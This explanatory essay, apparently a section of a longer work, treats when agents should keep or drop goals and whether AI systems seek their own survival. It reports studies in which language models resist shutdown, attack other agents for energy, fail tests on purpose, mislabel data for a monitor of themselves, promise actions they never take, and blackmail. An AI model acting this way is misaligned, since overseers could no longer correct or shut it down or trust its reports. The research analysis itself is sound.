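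The students gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. Yet the physician knew the same things in both versions. If the expected 15 years apply to patients who survive the operation, it would give the man an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, compared with 10 without it, and would also free him of pain.

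The same students saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, although that estimate is much less precise.

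Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome may be evidence that the decision-maker ignored something he knew, which is why they gave the students all the probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown, it is sensible to be suspicious of a surgeon whose patients keep dying. But a patient who spends her savings because of a gloomy prognosis and then survives will probably judge her decision too harshly. If she concludes that she should have ignored her doctors, she may make a worse decision next time.

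### From behaviour to what an agent should want

People commonly judge decisions by their results, but that doesn't show that they should. Many of the participants agreed that they shouldn't, but did it anyway. To call this an error, the experimenters needed a standard for good decisions that didn't come from the experiments themselves. Likewise, if a survey found that everyone in the world put survival first, we would still need an argument that they were right to.

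Biology doesn't provide the missing standard either. Houston and Rosenström distinguish economic rationality (maximising whatever an agent values) from biological rationality (maximising reproductive value, which is roughly an organism's expected contribution to future generations). A woman who has no children because she would rather spend her life studying birds may be economically rational but biologically irrational.

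Behaviour is much more informative about derived goals, because those depend on facts. Suppose a patient says that living with a breathing tube would be worse than death, and researchers then find that most people who have one are glad to be alive six months later. If she had refused the tube because she expected to be miserable, she now has a good reason to reconsider. But she may have always expected to adapt, and not want to become someone who is content with so little. She would then learn nothing new from the finding, and it couldn't settle whether she should be guided by what she wants now or by what she would want later.

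## Tests of artificial agents

Some computer programs have goals that a programmer wrote down, so researchers can test which rules for keeping and dropping goals work best without first inferring the goals from behaviour. Language models have no such list of goals. They learn from huge amounts of text, and many now use software tools as well as answering questions. Researchers who want to know whether a language model seeks its own survival have to infer this from its behaviour, as they do with juncos and patients.

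### When a program should drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specified when an agent may give up a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the rule. An agent is committed to a goal p, for a reason q, if:

1. it believes that p isn't true yet
2. it wants p to become true
3. it will go on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

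Under this rule, the builder who wants to live only to finish a bridge tries to survive the winter until spring comes, survival looks impossible, or a flood rules out the bridge. An ultimate goal doesn't depend on a further purpose (it has no q), so an agent can drop it only after achieving it or deciding that it can't be achieved.

Survival doesn't quite fit Cohen and Levesque's rule for commitment, because the agent has to believe that its goal, p, is currently false. Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that, under their definition, an agent commits to bringing something about, while a maintenance goal is to keep something as it is. A living agent therefore can't be committed to being alive, though it can be committed to having survived the winter.

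An agent that follows this rule will also keep a goal that now takes ten times the resources it once did, as long as the goal is still possible and the reason for it still holds. Levesque and colleagues admit in a footnote that letting priorities change would be better, so that an agent could drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. An agent that calculates expected utility adjusts its priorities automatically, but it has to keep recalculating.

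For teams, Levesque and colleagues propose a further rule that anyone who privately learns that a shared goal is achieved or impossible should then have the goal of letting the others know. Suppose one driver is leading another home, and the second driver recognises the road. She has achieved the goal, so without this rule she could pull over to enjoy the scenery and leave the first driver wondering what had happened to her.

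### Reconsidering plans in a changing world

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before they reconsider it, with cautious ones, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. Cautious agents noticed sooner that a plan had failed, so they did better when the world changed quickly.

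In a small model invented for illustration, every hole is ten steps away, and making a plan takes as long as one step. The hole has a fixed chance of disappearing during each step. The bold agent discovers that the hole is gone only when it arrives. A third agent also plans once, but it can see the hole as it walks and turns back if the hole disappears.

| Chance that the hole disappears during a step | Bold: holes reached per 1,000 units of time | Cautious | Plans once but watches the hole |
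|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 47 | 86 |
| 5% | 54 | 37 | 66 |
| 20% | 10 | 12 | 20 |

The third agent does best at every speed. It keeps its plan until it learns the plan can't work, much as Cohen and Levesque recommend. The model assumes that watching takes no time, and it leaves out the chance that a cautious agent might notice a better hole nearby when it replans.

The patient who outlived her prognosis can use the same approach. She should decide in advance what news, such as a clear scan, would make her reconsider her life, but she doesn't need to reconsider it every morning.

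### Forming new goals after a surprise

An agent that finds its plan blocked may need a different goal as well as a different plan. Researchers call one method for this goal-driven autonomy. The agent repeatedly:

1. compares what it expected with what it observes
2. looks for an explanation of any difference
3. forms a goal that suits the explanation
4. ranks that goal against the ones it already has.

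For example, a hospital robot delivering medicine expects the lift to arrive within a minute. When the lift doesn't arrive and the corridor lights are off, the robot concludes that the power has failed. It forms a goal to check whether anyone is trapped in the lift, and ranks this above a routine delivery.

Checking the lift is a derived goal if it comes from the robot's existing goal of keeping people safe. But a designer may have written the rule "after a power cut, check the lifts" with no further goal behind it. The robot would then check even a lift it knew to be empty, because it has no reason q that could stop holding.

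*La VIDA* (Addison, 2026), whose abstract was reprinted for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, considers an agent whose goals have all become invalid. A workshop version gives the example of Alfred, a household robot that loses its family on a sea voyage and ends up on a deserted island. Alfred works perfectly and has a full battery, but there is no laundry to do or floor to vacuum. Addison asks whether Alfred should deactivate itself.

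Addison gives Alfred something like a personality, with numbers for how conscientious or open it is and how much it values things such as achievement, security and tradition. Alfred ranks possible goals by their usefulness and by how well they fit these values, and it records how each attempt went. It picks goals from a library that the programmer wrote rather than inventing its own.

Over 100 runs of up to seven goals each, the version with these motivations achieved more useful goals on average than a version without them. Addison calls the results encouraging but "far from conclusive". The version without motivations was still in the family home, where it could clean, maintain itself or recharge, while the other was on the island, where it could also cook, farm and explore. These extra goals could explain the difference, and the programmer had decided how useful each goal was.

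The experiment also doesn't answer the question about deactivation, because Alfred's list included maintaining itself and recharging from the beginning. If Alfred had wanted only to serve its family, it would have had a reason to stay on as long as there was some chance of rescue, but without that chance it would have had no reason to prefer farming to switching itself off.

### A survival simulation

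In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents controlled by language models into a simulated 30-by-30 grid with scattered food. Acting used energy, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill one another for energy. The researchers explained these rules in the agents' instructions but didn't tell them to survive.

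In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and two of Google's Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may therefore have been a genuine survival instinct. But the fall could also mean that GPT-4o continues whatever kind of story the instructions seem to begin, and that a story about a starving creature would be more violent than one about a game.

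The samples are also very small. Every attack rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap as large as five attacks in one condition and one in the other would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

In another test, the agents were told to collect treasure and had 20 steps to do it. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always followed the instruction. When the agents had to cross poison that would soon kill them, four models followed it in 33.3% of trials, and three still followed it every time.

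The apparent conflict between survival and the task may not be real, because a dead agent can't collect treasure. The three models that always complied advanced an average of 6.7 squares, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them on the way. If so, even an agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had good reason to avoid the poison.

### Unclear instructions and unfinished work

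A model may resist being shut down because survival is one of its goals, because it is trying to finish its task, or because it misunderstood which of two instructions takes priority.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, review earlier experiments on resistance to shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues found that firmer instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that unclear instructions are part of the cause. Telling a model that it would never run again made resistance modestly more common in models that already showed it. The goal of finishing the current task doesn't easily explain this increase, since any shutdown interrupts the task, permanent or not.

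Training may also contribute. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, researchers at Palisade, which ran shutdown tests, pointed to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and coding. A model rewarded for solving problems may learn to get round anything that stops it, including a shutdown.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the task from the comparison. They asked a model twice whether to replace an existing AI system with a new one, casting it as the existing system in one version and the new system in the other. They counted how often the model recommended keeping the existing system when it was that system, but replacing it when it was the new one.

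Across 1,000 scenarios, most of the models trained to follow instructions gave different answers in the two roles more than 40% of the time. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2% better. This is good evidence of favouritism, because a model that cared only about getting the best system should give the same answer in both roles. But people also tend to defend their own jobs, and a model that had learned to write like them would show the same bias.

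The wording of a test can make this problem worse. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, asked models to choose between two actions and to report both "superficial" thoughts for the user and "true inner thoughts" that nobody would ever know. A model may take this as an invitation to write a character with a secret motive.

### A larger test with matched cases

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gave the model a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept a shutdown, hand over its work or report its own mistake. They defined self-preservation as any attempt by a model to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the model's reason.

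By this definition, the models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 trials, and in 70% of those trials the person didn't get the outcome they needed. The rate of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues counted this as delay, though they acknowledge that it can be reasonable.

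The models resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of trials, more often than they resisted anything else. Their actions often didn't match what they said. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, a model promised to take the necessary step but never did.

The models gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of these cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A stated reason may not be the real one, so Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When the model faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases where it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all trials, but cases where it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the model, cases where it cited the task fell by about half, and cases where it cited its own fate didn't change.

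The coffee robot's calculation would predict that second result, since a good backup makes the robot's survival less useful. The calculation also implies that a model should resist less when it is told that the alternatives to it are better, but telling models this did not significantly change how often they blocked the outcome.

The most useful results come from pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but change who or what is affected:

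| What the model did | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data for training a deception detector | 21% when the detector would monitor the model itself | 7% when it would monitor another AI or a human employee |
| Deliberately failed a knowledge test | 24% when a high score meant replacement and deletion | 5% when the score had no such result |
| Resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 10% when only its own memory was at stake | 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes |
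| Resisted a cut in costs | 51% when the cut would remove the model | 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool |

The first two pairs suggest that models sometimes treat a threat to themselves differently from other threats. The last two show that much apparent self-preservation has little to do with the self. The model that held on to its memory was probably protecting the clinic's notes, though anyone who saw only that behavior might think it feared deletion.

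### Telling the explanations apart

As with any other agent, offering a model an equally good successor can help show whether survival is one of its ultimate goals. But if the model is imitating human text, its behaviour should depend on what kind of character or story the wording of the offer suggests, even when the facts stay the same.

| Change to the test | Survival is an ultimate goal | Survival is a derived goal | The model imitates human text |
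|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good successor takes over all the work | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on how people in such stories behave |
| The same facts appear in different words | No change | No change | May change a lot |
| The model plays a character who doesn't mind dying | Still resists when its actions have real effects | Still resists if the work needs it | Stops resisting |

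No published test discussed here does all of this. Zhang and colleagues' knowledge test comes closest, because its two versions differ only in what happens to the model after a high score. But a model that expects deletion may also expect to lose the chance to do useful work. The study's other variants lower one pressure at a time and leave the other seven high, so none removes all the task-related reasons at once.

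Imitation is even harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues saved the reasoning of three models. Two of them described almost every trial as a test and still showed self-preservation. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that awareness of being tested is probably not the main cause. But a model that recognises a test may still be playing the part it thinks the test calls for.

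An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it described its situation as real, and 6.5% of the time when it called it a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

An agent can want something it learned to pursue by imitation. A child may learn to value honesty by copying her parents and then value it for its own sake. If a model that had learned from human text protected itself however the prompt was worded, and gave up other things to do so, the origin of this behaviour would be no reason to deny that survival was one of its goals. The current evidence is much weaker, because only some models respond to threats against themselves, and their responses vary widely with the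 model and the situation.

### Why an AI might not want to survive

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people expect AI systems to want survival because every intelligence they have known came from evolution. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that AI developers select differently from evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to stay alive leave no descendants. AI developers select the numbers inside a model, its design and its training methods by how well the result performs tasks. They don't select for the model's own persistence.

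Drexler doubts that an AI system has to be a single lasting individual. This goes further than Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that self-centred goals are something added to a mind. Developers can start dozens of models for one job and stop them when it is done. Copies can share what they learn, so a system can keep its knowledge without keeping any particular self.

Drexler also answers the argument that survival is useful for almost any goal. He points out that the argument applies to systems that *act* on final goals, and a system can reason about goals without acting on them. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), his revision of the essay, he accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways and that the argument is correct when its conditions hold. He claims only that survival drives don't arise by default and that some designs can avoid them.

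*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on LessWrong, challenges the idea that a system could be very capable without wanting anything. To finish a long task, a system has to keep finding ways around unexpected obstacles, which is much of what people mean by wanting something. This is a good objection to the title of Drexler's first essay. But a system that wants to finish a task in this sense has a reason to survive only as a means of finishing it, and loses that reason if another copy can take over.

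Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that Dan Hendrycks argues AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire instincts for self-preservation. Drexler thinks breeding domestic animals is a better comparison, since people choose the animals that are useful and pleasing to them. But dogs still try to stay alive, because breeders started with wolves that already did.

Drexler recognises a similar problem with language models. He thinks they can pick up survival-seeking behaviour from training text written by people who wanted to live, but that this behaviour depends on context and is easier to change than an animal's drive. The large differences between models in *SurvAIval* fit this view. They also show that a developer can't assume a model lacks this behaviour just because nobody intended it.

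### Whether to build machines that want to survive

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots a stake in their own survival. The robots would have vulnerable bodies and would need to keep their internal condition within safe limits, as animals do. Man and Damasio hoped that such machines might develop something like feelings, and that events would then matter to them.

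This proposal is close to the reverse of Ayn Rand's argument that an indestructible robot could have no values. Moen's reply to Rand also applies here. A machine that can break but feels nothing has no reason to mind breaking, so the proposal depends on whether vulnerability would produce feelings. If it did, the designers would have created something that could suffer when switched off.

Masumori and Ikegami see survival pressure as a possible way to make AI systems behave well. If systems that respect human values get more resources and support, cooperating will help them survive. But cooperation would be a derived goal, and a system that no longer needed people for its electricity would lose this reason to cooperate.

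Microsoft takes the opposite approach in the draft code of conduct it published for its models in September 2026. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above finishing a task.

Ranking control first is safer than giving obedience a large weight. The coffee robot with a weight of 8 on obeying its owner accepted shutdown when a poor backup made its survival worth 6, but it would have refused with no backup, when its survival was worth 9. A strict ranking removes this problem. If it only requires the model to comply when someone tells it to stop, it needn't take over everything else the model does, as a strict priority for survival would.

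A trained model may not follow a written rule, so it also helps to give the model less reason to resist. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting a model instead of deleting it where possible, and having a working fallback for its tasks. The fallback should help if the model is trying to complete its tasks, but a model with survival as an ultimate goal could still resist being replaced.
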